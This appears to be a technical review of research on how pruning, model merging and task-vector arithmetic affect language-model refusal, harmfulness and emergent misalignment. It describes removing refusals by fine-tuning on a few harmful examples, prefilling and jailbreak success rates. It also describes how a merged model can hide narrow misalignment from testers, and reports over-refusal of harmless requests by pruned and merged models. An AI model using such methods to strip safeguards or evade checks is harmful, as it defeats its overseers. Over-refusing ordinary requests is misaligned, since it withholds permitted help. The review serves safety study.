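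The paper describes these abilities as largely intact, which slightly overstates the results. The pruned Llama model classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2% before pruning. The scores also depend on prefilling. Without it, the pruned models refused nearly every time they were asked to explain why a request was harmful, whereas the original Qwen model had refused only 1% of the time. The pruned models still have the knowledge, but anyone using one for content moderation would first have to get past its refusals.

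The models also responded worse to harmless requests close to a forbidden subject. The team wrote ordinary questions about personal finance, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered most of the questions, but the smaller model began 73% of its answers with an apology, and the larger 46%.

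General ability fell slightly. Trivia accuracy dropped by four percentage points in both Llama and the smaller Qwen model, and their average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by four or five points. Llama also became worse at following instructions, though deleting the next-ranked weights did more damage.

When the team used Wei and colleagues' method to remove refusal from Qwen, instead of harmful answers, the model still wrote fluently but lost some of its ability to say what was wrong with a request. For example, it said a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

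### Suppressed ability and erased knowledge

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples to test whether the harmful knowledge was gone. This partly restored harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests. Thirty examples cannot teach a model the facts it needs to answer requests on so many subjects, so most of those facts must have still been in the remaining weights.

How much harmfulness came back after fine-tuning depends on the measure. In the paper's printed examples, StrongREJECT often gave the pruned and unpruned models similar scores. Asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, the unpruned model produced a full specification and scored 0.95. The pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description of the tool but scored 0.81. The team therefore had another model rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious person, on a scale from 1 to 10. The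 unpruned models had a median score of 9, and the pruned models gave many more answers that scored 4 or below.

Pruning may therefore make misuse take more work, but the experiment tested an attack with only thirty examples. It doesn't show that the protection would last against someone with thousands. Orgad and colleagues use pruning to study how models work and don't propose it as a finished safeguard.

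### Does safety training create the separation?

Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training concentrates a model's ability to produce harmful answers in a small set of weights, which makes that ability easier to remove. To compare models before and after this training, they pruned each one at many thresholds and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness they could get without trivia accuracy falling by more than a given amount.

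With prefilling and accuracy loss limited to five percentage points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the instruction-tuned Llama model but 48% in the base model, which has had only pretraining. But in the base versions of Qwen, the reductions were 93% and 94%, almost the same as in the instruction-tuned versions. The team suggests that Qwen's pretraining data included examples of safe behaviour, since the base models refused or gave warnings in 40 to 48% of their answers. That may be right, but an OLMo-3 checkpoint from the middle of its training refused or gave warnings at a similar rate (45%), and pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 46%.

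The OLMo-3 checkpoints provide better evidence because they come from successive stages of training a single model. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved while trivia accuracy fell by at most ten percentage points. The last column shows how much of that reduction remained when the team also disabled refusal, which it did only for the instruction-tuned checkpoints.

| OLMo-3 7B checkpoint | Prefilling | Refusal disabled, then prefilling |
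|---|---|---|
| Base | 47% | – |
| After mid-training | 55% | – |
| After training on long texts | 78% | – |
| After supervised training | 82% | 39% |
| After preference training | 98% | 94% |
| After reinforcement training | 99% | 96% |

After supervised training, pruning mainly strengthened refusal, so most of its effect disappeared once refusal was gone. After preference training, pruning also impaired the harmful answers themselves.

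The size of this jump depends on how much accuracy loss one tolerates. These checkpoints originally answered only 43 to 45% of the trivia questions correctly, so a ten-point loss is more than a fifth of their accuracy. When the loss is limited to a tenth of the original accuracy, the reductions for the last three checkpoints are 29, 37 and 29%, so they hardly differ. Preference training does seem to have made harmful answers easier to separate from other abilities, but removing them still lowers accuracy. It's unclear what caused the change, since each stage used new data as well as a new training method. Orgad and colleagues call for experiments that control the training directly.

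The results also depended on model size. With prefilling, the team could not separate harmful answers from general ability in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. It could in the version with seven billion, but with a significant loss of accuracy. The two larger versions gave the best results.

### Pruning that strengthens refusal

Pruning can make a model look safer while leaving much of its harmful ability intact, as it did with Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training. With prefilling, pruning reduced harmfulness by 90%, and the share of answers with a refusal or warning rose from 40% to 82%. With refusal disabled first, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 40%.

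This complicates the results of Si, Li and colleagues (2026), who worked mainly on Mistral models in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do the same task on their own. They propose that models also contain subnetworks responsible for unsafe behaviour, and that pruning can remove them.

Their method needs no gradients, so it runs on a single modest graphics processor. It computes two Wanda scores for each weight, one on the model's own unsafe answers and one on safe answers, leaving out the prompts in both cases, and divides the unsafe score by the safe one. Both scores include the size of the weight, which nearly cancels in the division, so the ratio mostly measures which inputs to a matrix are larger during unsafe answers. An input might be larger because it helps produce the unsafe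 answer or because it works to suppress that answer, and the ratio can't distinguish these cases as a signed score can.

The method then picks the matrix with the highest total, deletes 10% of that matrix's weights, recalculates the scores and repeats until 3% of the model is gone. A more thorough version, called beam search, keeps several candidate models at each step. Working gradually preserves much more of the model's answer quality. When Si and colleagues deleted 3% uniformly in one pass, Mistral 7B's average answer quality fell from 8.07 to 2.70 out of 10, compared with 7.13 after beam search. In the three Mistral models where the team counted the deletions, all of them were in the output matrices of the attention layers and the second matrix of the MLPs.

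The table shows beam search results for four models. The Llama model is a version whose safety training broke down during later fine-tuning.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
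| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

After pruning, Mistral 7B's refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned model gave a lower probability to the first word of an unsafe answer and a higher probability to typical refusal phrases. It also resisted jailbreaks better. One attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 54% of the time before pruning and 22% afterwards.

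These gains are useful and much larger than the incidental ones Hasan and colleagues saw after light pruning. But stronger refusal could explain them, and Si and colleagues did not test their models with refusal disabled or report a comparison with pruning random weights. Orgad and colleagues' result on a later release of the same Mistral model suggests that much of the harmful ability could remain. Most of the models also refused more harmless requests, though the Llama model refused fewer.

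The unsafe rates may be too low as well. An answer counted as unsafe only if a classifier flagged it and it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The list includes the word "illegal", so a harmful answer that warned the reader that the act was illegal would count as safe. The same rule applies before and after pruning, but it misses more harmful answers from a model that has begun to add warnings.

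### Pruning before harmful fine-tuning

If many kinds of harmful behaviour share weights, fine-tuning on one kind could strengthen the others, which might explain emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested this with three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance, each with 6,000 examples. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples, had it answer the remaining 1,000 prompts, and used those answers to score the weights. They then went back to the original model, deleted the weights they had selected using these scores, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

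The test consisted of harmless, open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if GPT-4o rated it both misaligned and coherent, and it was not about the subject of the training data. An unpruned model fine-tuned on risky financial advice responded to "Hey I feel bored" by suggesting street racing on deserted roads at night. The pruned model suggested daydreaming about radical life changes.

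Pruning substantially reduced such answers, and in most cases removing weights selected using one dataset worked about as well against fine-tuning on another. Removing random weights had no such effect. The pruned models learned to give the bad advice in the training data as readily as the unpruned ones, so pruning limited how far the behaviour spread but did not block the fine-tuning. General abilities mostly survived, but the smaller Qwen model became clearly worse at coding when the extreme sports data was used to select the weights.

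One result is evidence that harmful behaviors don't all share a single mechanism. When the team deleted the weights used to answer harmful requests and then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. Complying with harmful requests and giving bad advice unprompted seem to depend on largely different weights.

How long the protection would last is also uncertain, because the team used only one fine-tuning recipe. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related method that leaves the weights in place and limits how much fine-tuning strengthens a few internal features. It cut emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued, apparently through other features or layers. Misalignment may return in a similar way after weights are deleted. Stopping fine-tuning early is a simpler precaution. *Overtrained, Not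 Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and in most cases early stopping avoided it while keeping over 90% of performance on the training task.

### Necessary or sufficient

Deletion shows that a model, as it stands, needs certain weights to write harmful answers normally, but it doesn't show that those weights are enough to produce such answers or that the harmful content is stored in them. The recovery after 30 examples also shows that this need is limited, because the rest of the network can learn to work without the deleted weights.

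*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the effects of both removing and adding a subspace of a model's activations. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while removing a random subspace of the same size left misalignment at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the activations of a model that had never had the harmful fine-tuning produced broad misalignment, and adding more of it produced more misalignment. However, applying the same projection to the weight updates during fine-tuning had no effect, so a result about activations does not carry over directly to weights. A comparable test for the weights that Orgad and colleagues found would be to scale them up in an intact model and see whether it starts giving harmful answers.

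## What happens to safety when models are merged?

A merged model usually refuses harmful requests if all its parents do. If one parent answers such requests, the merged model's safety often falls between that of its parents, but it can also be less safe than any of them. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) merged a chat model that gave safe answers to 98% of harmful requests with a biology model that did so for 48%. The merged models scored from about 80 to 96%, depending mainly on the method used to choose the proportions. Later experiments suggest that some safety behaviours survive merging much better than others.

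### How the main methods combine weights

Linear averaging takes the weighted mean of each weight across the parents:

θ(merged) = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + …, where the α's add up to 1

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the common ancestor, 0.54 in one parent and still 0.50 in the other. Averaging the two parents gives 0.52, which keeps half of the change from fine-tuning. Averaging therefore dilutes anything that only one parent learned.

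Averaging also shortens lists of numbers that point in different directions. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 0.71. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, avoids this by moving along the arc between the two lists instead of the straight line. Song and Zheng give the formula as

SLERP(θ₁, θ₂; α) = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

where Ω is the angle between the lists and α is the share of the second. In the example, the halfway point is (0.71, 0.71), with a length of 1.

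For models with a recent common ancestor, SLERP often gives nearly the same results as averaging. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found this in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, where they merged two fine-tuned models using Arcee AI's *mergekit*. Both models had a cosine similarity above 0.99987 to the ancestor in every layer, so averaging hardly shortened the weight vectors and SLERP had little to correct.

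Task arithmetic adds the parents' task vectors to their common ancestor, each multiplied by a scaling factor. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two ways in which combining task vectors loses information. Small, unimportant changes in some models dilute an important change in another, and changes with opposite signs partly cancel. Their method, TIES, tries to prevent both in three steps:

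1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes, typically the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining changes across all the models and taking the sign of the total.
3. Average only the remaining changes that have the elected sign, ignoring the zeros.

TIES then multiplies the result by a scaling factor and adds it to the ancestor. The next table shows an invented example with four weights, where trimming keeps the three largest changes in each vector.

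| Weight | Vector A | Vector B | A after trimming | B after trimming | Elected sign | TIES | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 | + | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 0.10 | −0.60 | 0.10 | − | −0.60 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | + | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | + | 0.15 | 0.125 |

Vector A is about four times as long as vector B. The two vectors change weights 1 and 2 in opposite directions, and A's larger changes determine the sign of the total for both. The merge therefore drops B's changes to those weights, including B's largest, and keeps A's at full strength. B determines the sign only at weight 4, where trimming has removed A's change. If every number in B were five times as large, B would also determine the sign at weight 1. TIES therefore favours the model that fine-tuning changed most, whether those changes produce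 refusals, better arithmetic or harmful advice.

TIES usually preserves skills better than averaging, but it still loses a lot. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned copies of T5-Large, an older Google model, on different tasks, and the separate models scored 88.8% on average. Averaging them into one model reduced this to 59.6%, and TIES with default settings reduced it to 74.4%. If a merged model refuses somewhat less often than its safest parent, the cause may be this general loss of skills rather than a weakness specific to safety training.

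Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, reduce interference by deleting changes at random. Their method, DARE, removes a share p of the changes in a task vector and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, a change of 0.001 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 0.01. Its expected value stays the same:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

Each number in a layer's output is a sum over thousands of weights, so the random errors largely cancel. In the simplest case, with 4,096 equal contributions, the typical error is about 5%.

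Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with little loss of skill, and 99% in the largest models. When they didn't rescale the remaining changes, deleting just 30 or 40% made results noticeably worse. DARE also failed on models that had gone through further pretraining, which changes the weights much more than fine-tuning does. People usually apply DARE before another merging method. DARE-TIES, for example, replaces the trimming step in TIES with random deletion. The results suggest that fine-tuning stores skills redundantly, but the tests covered language understanding, instruction following, mathematics and coding, not refusal.

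### Merging a safe model with a less safe one

Hammoud and colleagues merged general chat models with specialist models. They paired Llama 3 8B Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biology model, and Mistral 7B Instruct with MAmmoTH2, a science and mathematics model. They also made a three-way merge of the two Mistral-family models and WizardMath, another mathematics model.

Each model's safety score is the share of its answers to 1,733 unsafe prompts that a classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled safe. The table shows the scores for merges made with TIES. For the pairs, DARE-TIES gave results within about one percentage point of these.

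| | Llama 3 + OpenBioLLM | Mistral + MAmmoTH2 | Mistral + WizardMath + MAmmoTH2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, in the order named | 97.9%, 48.3% | 91.5%, 64.8% | 91.6%, 80.0%, 65.0% |
| Grid search | 89.3% | 72.7% | 76.5% |
| Tuned on domain data | 79.8% | 61.6% | 49.1% |
| Tuned on domain and safety data | 96.0% | 78.1% | 76.6% |

In the grid search, the team tried many settings and reported the merge with the highest accuracy in the specialist subject. With SLERP, the Llama pair scored 82.3% for safety, lower than with TIES. All of the grid-search merges of this pair answered 74.1% of biology questions correctly, more than either parent (68.9% for Llama 3 and 71.8% for OpenBioLLM). But the TIES merge gave unsafe answers to about one unsafe prompt in nine, compared with one in 48 for Llama 3.

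These scores don't show how merging in equal parts would affect safety, since the search could weight either parent more heavily. They also provide little evidence about sign conflicts in TIES. Hammoud and colleagues treat the chat model as the starting point, so a merge of two models has only one task vector and no sign conflicts to resolve. This may be why TIES and DARE-TIES give such similar results for the pairs.

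### What happens when nobody measures safety

In tuning on domain data, an algorithm chooses the proportions in which the models are mixed. Hammoud and colleagues used an evolutionary search that tries many mixes, keeps those that best reproduce the specialist models' answers, and then tries similar ones. The specialist models generated both the questions and the answers, and none of this data concerned safety.

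In the table, tuning this way made every merge less safe than the grid search did. The Mistral merges were less safe than their least safe parent. In the three-way merge, each parent gave safe answers to at least 65% of the prompts, but the merged model did so for only 49.1%. Testing all of the parents therefore doesn't guarantee that the merge will score at least as high as the lowest-scoring one.

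Some of the damage came from the quality of the tuning data. When the team replaced the self-written questions with real ones from medical benchmarks, the Llama merge's safety score rose from 79.8% to 89.7%, about the same as in the grid search. Two other methods also did better with domain data alone: SLERP scored 86.0%, and LM-Cocktail, which sets each model's proportion by how well it answers sample questions, scored 92.6%. Merging without considering safety therefore doesn't always produce an unsafe model, but nothing in the process prevents that outcome.

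Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to treat safety as one more skill to preserve. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, the parents answer them, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. The search then looks for a mix that reproduces both these refusals and the specialists' answers. It minimises

loss on safety data + α × loss on domain data

with α = 0.3 in the main experiments. This raised the Llama merge to 96.0% with TIES and 90.7% with SLERP. Using 200 questions of each kind instead of 1,000 gave 95.6%, so the method doesn't need much data. Giving the domain data equal weight, with α = 1, lowered the safety score to 88.9% without improving biology.

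The search adjusts only the settings of the merge, such as the proportions, and leaves the parent models unchanged. In the Llama pair, it raised the safety score by 16 points compared with domain tuning, while accuracy in biology stayed about the same (73.6% against 73.2%). Safety could therefore be changed separately from biological knowledge in these merges. The Mistral pair recovered less safety, scoring 78.1% compared with 91.5% for its safer parent. In the three-way merge, safety data made TIES no safer than the grid search had, but it raised DARE-TIES from 72.8% to 81.1%.

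The scores may overstate the recovery, because the team didn't test for over-refusal. Llama Guard 2 also selected the refusals for tuning and judged the final answers, so the search could have overfitted to its particular standards. The method also needs at least one parent model that already refuses well.

### When every parent refuses

Merging models that all still refuse harmful requests is much less risky. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.0% on plain harmful requests for merges of fine-tuned Llama 2 models and four other families of chat models.

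Simple algebra suggests why. Let P be the weights of a pretrained model and s the change that safety training makes, so the chat model is P + s. Two people then fine-tune copies of the chat model on harmless tasks, which adds the changes a and b. The average of their models is

½(P + s + a) + ½(P + s + b) = P + s + ½(a + b)

Averaging halves what each person added but leaves s unchanged. If the second person had started from the pretrained model instead, their model would be P + b, and the average would be P + ½s + ½(a + b), which contains only half of the safety training.

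A model that keeps all of s may still fail to refuse, because fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals, as Wei and colleagues found with Llama 2 chat. But merging also halves the changes that did this damage, and some people use merging to repair fine-tuned models. Keeping half of s doesn't necessarily preserve half the refusals, since a model's behaviour can change abruptly as its weights change gradually.

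### Refusing without grading harm

Choudhary and colleagues tested whether merging could combine two safety skills. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse jailbreaks while answering harmless requests. They then merged the two copies in equal parts, using four methods.

| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
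|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept nearly all of the refusal but almost none of the grading. They also refused 19 to 27% of harmless prompts, while the original model refused 7%.

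The merged models clearly lost the ability to report a graded judgment, but they may still be able to recognise harm. Guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so a score of 0.6% suggests that the model rarely gives a grade at all. It may be refusing or answering the prompt instead. The original Gemma scored just 0.3%, although it could presumably recognise some dangerous medical requests. Zhao and colleagues showed that a model's internal signal for harmfulness can persist when its behaviour changes, but the Gemma experiment didn't look for such a signal in the merged models.

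Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss to the size of the task vectors. Refusal training used nearly 262,000 examples, while grading used about 9,000. In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector, with lengths of 0.84 to 1.41 against 0.20 to 0.35. The two vectors were almost unrelated in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the two skills weren't opposites. Where the vectors had opposite signs, the refusal vector's sign prevailed 73.5% of the time.

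This explains the TIES results well, because TIES keeps only the larger change when two changes to a weight conflict. It explains the linear merge less well, because an equal average contains half of the grading vector however long the refusal vector is. Perhaps half wasn't enough to make the model give grades, or perhaps the larger refusal changes overrode the grading even at half strength. Adding half of the grading vector to Gemma without the refusal vector would help distinguish these possibilities.

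To test the role of size, the team retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, which cut the number of large changes in the refusal vector by a factor of about 40. They then repeated the merges.

| Model | Harm graded correctly: full → matched data | Jailbreaks refused: full → matched data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% → 0.4% | 88.0% → 77.0% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% → 10.5% | 81.1% → 58.8% |
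| SLERP merge | 12.9% → 10.5% | 81.2% → 58.8% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% → 0.4% | 82.2% → 69.2% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% → 20.0% | 85.3% → 29.2% |

Refusal survived less well in every merge, as the size explanation predicts. But grading recovered only with DARE-TIES, and even then it stayed worse than guessing. The rerun therefore supports size as a reason refusal survives, but not as a full explanation of why grading disappears. It also changed two things at once, since the new refusal model was weaker at refusing before any merging. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest merging the original models with their task vectors scaled to the same length.

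They also looked for the attention heads that each skill needs. An evolutionary search found that the grading model could work with 76 of its 104 heads and the refusal model with 63, with 46 heads on both lists. In the linear merge, 82% of the heads needed only for refusal were still necessary, compared with 43% of those needed only for grading. With DARE-TIES, only 5 of the 17 refusal-only heads remained necessary, yet the model refused 85.3% of jailbreaks, so refusal can apparently survive even if a merged model relies on different heads. These lists are rough because the team ran one search per model, and a different set of heads might have worked equally well.

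### Merging misaligned models

Emergent misalignment can be used to test the opposite case, in which a parent model has learned bad behaviour that nobody wants in the merge. Orgad and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by deleting weights before the harmful fine-tuning. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, instead studied models that were already misaligned, using versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Both kinds of training also made the models give misaligned answers to general questions.

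The merges combined adapters instead of whole models. An adapter is a set of low-rank changes that fine-tuning adds to the frozen original weight matrices. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained in different mixes. A score of 100% means the level in the original misaligned model if the partner was harmless, or a level exactly in proportion to the parents' shares if the partner was also misaligned.

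| Partner's share of the mix | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

When both parents were misaligned, the merged model kept 83 to 96% of the behaviour, even though one parent was trained on medical advice and the other on financial advice. The algebra for safety training may also explain this. If the two adapters share a component that causes broad misalignment, averaging them halves the part specific to each but leaves the shared part at full strength.

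When a misaligned adapter was merged with a harmless one, misaligned behaviour fell much faster than the misaligned adapter's share of the merge. At a 70% share, only 37% of the behaviour remained in Qwen and 19% in Llama. At equal shares, almost none remained.

Zhou and Rodolà had scaled the harmless adapters to the same length as the misaligned ones, which people who merge models in practice may not do. They therefore repeated the test on Llama without scaling. An adapter trained for information retrieval eliminated the misalignment with a share of only 10%. This is encouraging, but the experiments cover only adapters, and changes to whole models also affect parts that adapters leave unchanged.

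### Why a check for broad misbehaviour can mislead

A merged model that no longer misbehaves on general questions may still give the harmful advice that its parent learned. Zhou and Rodolà tested for this with two sets of eight questions. One set contained general questions, such as what the model would wish for or how to make money quickly. The other adapted each question to the subject of the harmful training, such as how a doctor could make money quickly.

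The broad misbehaviour nearly always faded first. When a harmless adapter made up 40% of the mix, the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its misaligned medical answers. Across four models and seven mixes, the narrow misbehaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. In most of the other six, either little had changed yet or both behaviours had almost gone.

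This could mislead a tester. In a made-up example, a model gives misaligned answers to 40% of general questions and 40% of medical ones before merging. If merging leaves 10% of the first behaviour and 37% of the second, the rates fall to 4% for general questions and about 15% for medical ones. Someone who asks the merged model 20 general questions then has a 44% chance of seeing no misaligned answers, compared with 4% for 20 medical questions. But a tester who doesn't know what data the parent models learned from has little reason to choose medical questions.

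Zhou and Rodolà suggest that the narrow behaviour is stored more redundantly than the broad misalignment. When they kept random subsets of a single adapter's changes, without merging anything, more of the narrow behaviour survived in all 30 comparisons. Keeping the largest quarter of the changes in Qwen preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. This suggests that the large changes matter most, but a random quarter has only about a quarter of the adapter's total effect unless it is scaled up, as in DARE. Part of the loss may therefore come from weakening the adapter rather than from removing the large changes.

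The measurements look fairly reliable. The main judge's labels matched a human's on 90% of 62 answers, and the result held when the judge's thresholds were changed. The evidence is strongest for medical advice, because Zhou and Rodolà had to write the matching financial questions themselves.

### When merging keeps, dilutes or spreads safety

The safety of a merged model seems to depend most on what its parents have in common. Merging tends to preserve refusals when the parents all descend from one chat model and still refuse harmful requests. It also tends to preserve a fault that the parents share, even when each acquired it from different data. Merging can therefore spread misalignment, because models derived from the merged model inherit the fault.

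If only one parent has a behaviour, the merge may dilute it a great deal or hardly at all. The equal linear merge of the two Gemma models kept 92% of the refusal model's refusal rate, although the other parent refused almost nothing. An equal merge of a misaligned adapter with a harmless one kept only about 1% of the broad misalignment. The Gemma refusal vector was much longer than the vector it was merged with, while the two adapters had equal lengths. The experiments differ in other ways too, but they show that the proportions alone aren't enough to predict the result.

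Merging is also a poor way to create a behaviour that no parent model has. Zhou and Rodolà tested this with models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A model trained on two such tasks together extracted a hidden word 23.7% of the time, although neither task involved hidden words. Models trained on only one of the tasks did so at most 9.5% of the time, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6%. If some good behaviour arises only from training on several kinds of safety data together, merging separately trained models may not reproduce it.

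No merging method is safest in every case. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested merged versions of an eight-billion-weight DeepSeek reasoning model on 400 harmful requests. The original model responded safely to 71.5% of them. Averaging and task arithmetic both scored 75.2%, DARE-TIES 64.5%, and two versions of TIES 64.0% and 62.0%. The improvement is only 15 requests and could be chance, but the losses of 28 to 38 requests are less likely to be. In Zhou and Rodolà's tests, however, TIES removed more misalignment than averaging did. When a harmless adapter was given a 10% share of the merge in Qwen, 85% of the broad misalignment remained with linear merging and 48% with TIES.

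Choosing a merge by its benchmark score adds a further risk. Trying many mixes and publishing the one that scores highest is much like Hammoud and colleagues' search on domain data, which produced their least safe models. The prompt format can also change, because mergekit has an option to adopt the template most common among the parents. Testing the parents therefore can't replace testing the finished merge in the format that users will receive. That test should include harmful requests, harmless requests and questions about the subjects on which each parent was fine-tuned.

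## Can adding or averaging weights restore lost safety?

Adding or averaging weights can restore many of the refusals that a chat model loses when someone fine-tunes it on harmless data. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 7B chat on ordinary instructions, code or mathematics. The share of harmful questions that got unsafe answers rose from 2% to an average of 22%. Adding a precomputed vector to the weights then reduced the share to 5%, and the models kept nearly all of their new skills. But researchers have tested most such repairs only on plain harmful requests, so it is less clear how well they work against jailbreaks.

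### Adding a safety vector

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals because nothing in the data penalises changes that weaken them. If a small change to a weight makes the model better at mathematics but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, fine-tuning will still make that change.

The repair uses the task vectors of Ilharco and colleagues. A safety vector is the difference between a model with safety training and the same model without it. Subtracting the pretrained model from the chat model would not isolate safety, because training for chat also teaches a model to be helpful. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead make an unsafe copy of the chat model by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. This removes refusals but leaves most of the helpfulness. The repair is then

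θ(repaired) = θ(fine-tuned) + γ × (θ(chat) − θ(unsafe copy))

where γ is a scaling factor. The table shows an invented model with two weights, one that matters for refusal and one that matters for mathematics. The safety vector is (1.0, 2.0) − (0.6, 2.1) = (0.4, −0.1).

| Model | Refusal weight | Mathematics weight |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Unsafe copy | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 0.8 | 2.5 |
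| Repaired, γ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.45 |
| Repaired, γ = 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Average of chat and fine-tuned models | 0.9 | 2.25 |

With γ = 0.5, the refusal weight returns to its original value and the model keeps nine tenths of its gain in mathematics. With γ = 1, the refusal weight ends up higher than in the chat model, which could cause over-refusal, and the model loses more of its gain in mathematics. In a real model, nobody knows in advance how far fine-tuning has moved the weights in the opposite direction to the safety vector, so developers have to find the right γ by testing.

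Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on five datasets: instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, plus code and mathematics. GPT-4 judged the answers to 550 harmful questions. On average, 34% of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning with adapters, and 13% were unsafe after the repair. The 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from the same collection, so a second collection with different categories is a fairer test. On the second collection, the repair reduced unsafe answers from 18% to 6% with adapters and from 11% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning, which matches the original chat model's rate.

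The repair barely affected performance on the new tasks. With adapters, accuracy in mathematics stayed at 26.4%, and the share of coding problems solved fell from 15.9% to 14.6%, still above the original model's 11.6%. For the copy trained on Chinese instructions, safety improved as γ increased to 1, where it matched the original chat model, and task performance hardly changed.

The repair worked less well in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of the questions, the original model gave unsafe answers 10% of the time. Two of the adapter models averaged 54% unsafe answers after fine-tuning and 27% after the repair. The harmful questions used to make the safety vector were in English, which may explain part of the difference.

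### Averaging with the original model

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) averages the chat model with its fine-tuned version, which requires neither harmful data nor an unsafe copy. The fine-tuned version gets a share λ of the average, so the merged model keeps that share of every change from fine-tuning, whether useful or harmful. In the two-weight example, an equal average restores half of the lost refusal and loses half of the gain in mathematics. Real models did much better. The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned separately on conversations between patients and doctors and on reasoning problems. The medical score measures similarity to reference answers, with a maximum of 1.

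| Model | Medical score | Harmful requests answered | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.524 | 1.2% | 61.3% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.571 | 38.9% | 67.8% | 12.4% |
| Averaged | 0.574 | 4.1% | 69.2% | 6.4% |

The harmful requests come from HEx-PHI. On AdvBench, averaging cut the medical model's attack success rate from 30.1% to 0.3%. It also restored much of the model's ability to follow detailed instructions, which fine-tuning had damaged, so averaging seems to undo forgetting in general, not just the loss of refusals.

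Averaging worked less well for Qwen2.5 7B. The model answered 17.9% of the HEx-PHI requests after training on reasoning and 12.3% after averaging, compared with 9.1% for the original model.

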